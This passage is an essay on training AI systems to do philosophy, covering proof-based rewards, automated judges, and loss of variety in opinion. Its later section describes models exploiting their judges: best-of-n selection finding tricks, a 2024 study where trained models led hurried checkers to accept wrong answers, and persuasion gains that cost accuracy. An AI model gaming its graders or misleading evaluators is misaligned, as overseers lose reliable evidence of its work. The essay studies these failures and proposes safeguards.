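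AI systems could still make progress on parts of philosophy that use proofs. In 2000 Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations of different sizes can satisfy a short list of conditions, each of which most people find plausible. Software can check a proof like this, so developers could reward a model for finding new ones. A person would have to decide whether a result is interesting and which condition to give up.

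Another reply is that Dai expects the wrong thing of philosophy. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought philosophers should clear up the confusions that language creates and shouldn't propose theories. Language models are already good at rewriting muddled sentences and pointing out ambiguous words, and companies have commercial reasons to make them better at it, so on this view philosophical ability may arrive soon. But Claude Opus 4 failed at this kind of task when it confused a report of Aunt Dahlia's moral belief with a moral claim. Feeling that a confusion has gone is also weak evidence that it has, and clarifying every word may still not tell someone whether to experiment on pigs.

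A reader of Dai's 2023 post objected that good philosophy needs regular contact with reality, because people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning. The reader expected to learn more from building a company than from thinking hard alone. Developers could reward philosophical reasoning for practical results, such as whether a negotiation succeeds. That might well improve judgement about people and plans. But both physicalists and dualists have run successful companies, so rewarding practical results wouldn't help determine whether the mind is physical.

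Thane Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* is one attempt to supply the theory Dai says is missing. It treats philosophical reasoning as the ability to divide a subject into parts that people can study separately, as happened when physics and psychology became different fields. This describes fairly well how questions leave philosophy, but it fits Gettier's cases less well, because there philosophers knew what they were studying and disagreed about what to say.

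### What speed and volume change

In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros compare AI's possible effect on philosophy with that of writing, which freed philosophers from relying on memory. They explain that software could trace which positions across the field support or contradict each other, answer objections as a Platonist would, and translate arguments into formal logic. A philosopher of language could find out in an afternoon that her theory conflicts with something she believes about ethics, when before she might have waited years for a colleague who knew both subjects to point it out.

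These tools find errors but leave the final judgment to the philosopher, so they mostly strengthen the parts of philosophical feedback that already work. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could do philosophy faster than most science because philosophers rarely need laboratories.

The supply of human judgement won't grow in the same way. Cooper's raters needed about ten minutes for a short text. At that rate, a million critiques would take one person about 83 years of full-time work. Developers will therefore use automated judges, as some journal referees already do, for nearly all of a large training run, and people will see only a small sample.

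Volume may also reduce the variety of opinion. When a thousand philosophers disagree, some may be right by luck or stubbornness, and the others can learn from them later. If copies of one model do most of the world's philosophical work, they will all miss whatever that model misses. A reader commenting on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning until they consistently agreed with each other and with careful human reasoners. Dai answered that the models might all fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to test.

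Most such failures would do limited harm. Carlsmith points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster. He is more concerned about mistakes that people can't undo, such as AI systems making early decisions about how to govern or settle space that humans don't understand well enough to correct.

### When the judge becomes the target

A judge's mistakes do more damage when a system is optimised for that judge's approval. Suppose one essay in a thousand contains a trick that earns top marks from a particular judge however bad the argument is. If a developer generates ten essays and keeps the judge's favourite, there is about a 1 per cent chance that a trick is among them. With a thousand essays the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten thousand it is almost certain. The judge is as accurate on a typical essay as before, but its favourite is no longer good evidence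 of a sound argument. Reinforcement learning finds tricks faster, because each time a trick is rewarded, the system becomes more likely to use it again.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This doesn't show that the arguments were bad, since good reasons can also persuade people. But in a 2025 study of 19 language models and about 77,000 people, Hackenburg's team found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate.

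Training can have this effect unintentionally. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval when answering questions about a passage and writing programs. People had only a few minutes to check each answer. After training, they approved more answers and accepted wrong ones more often, although the models were no better at the tasks. As in Kenton's experiment, the researchers could see this only because they knew the right answers.

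Philosophers may be harder to fool than people checking a program in a hurry, and a critic who argues against each essay makes some tricks less likely to work. But neither solves a problem that Carlsmith describes. A very capable system may be able to predict how people's answers to a question will change depending on how it explains the question. It can't settle which explanation is fair by asking them, because it would also have to choose how to word that question. A system trained on grades for its essays could learn to choose the explanation that earns the best grade, without saying anything false.

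Combining feedback loops helps if they have different weaknesses. Readers may rate an essay highly because it is long, but a program that checks whether the conclusion follows won't reward length. An argument that passes this check can still get agreed cases wrong, and a critic who has read the literature may still find fault with one that passes both tests. If a developer adds all the scores together, however, the model may earn most of its reward from the weakest feedback loop. Requiring a minimum score from each is safer, because a trick then has to work on all of them.

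Developers can also keep some judges out of training. They might reward a model according to one panel's grades and have a different panel, with more time, grade a sample of its essays every few weeks. If the first panel's grades keep rising and the second's don't, the model has probably begun to exploit the first panel, and the developers should stop training. They must not use the second panel's grades to choose which version of the model to keep, or those grades will gradually become a target too. The second panel also won't detect a trick that works on philosophers in general.
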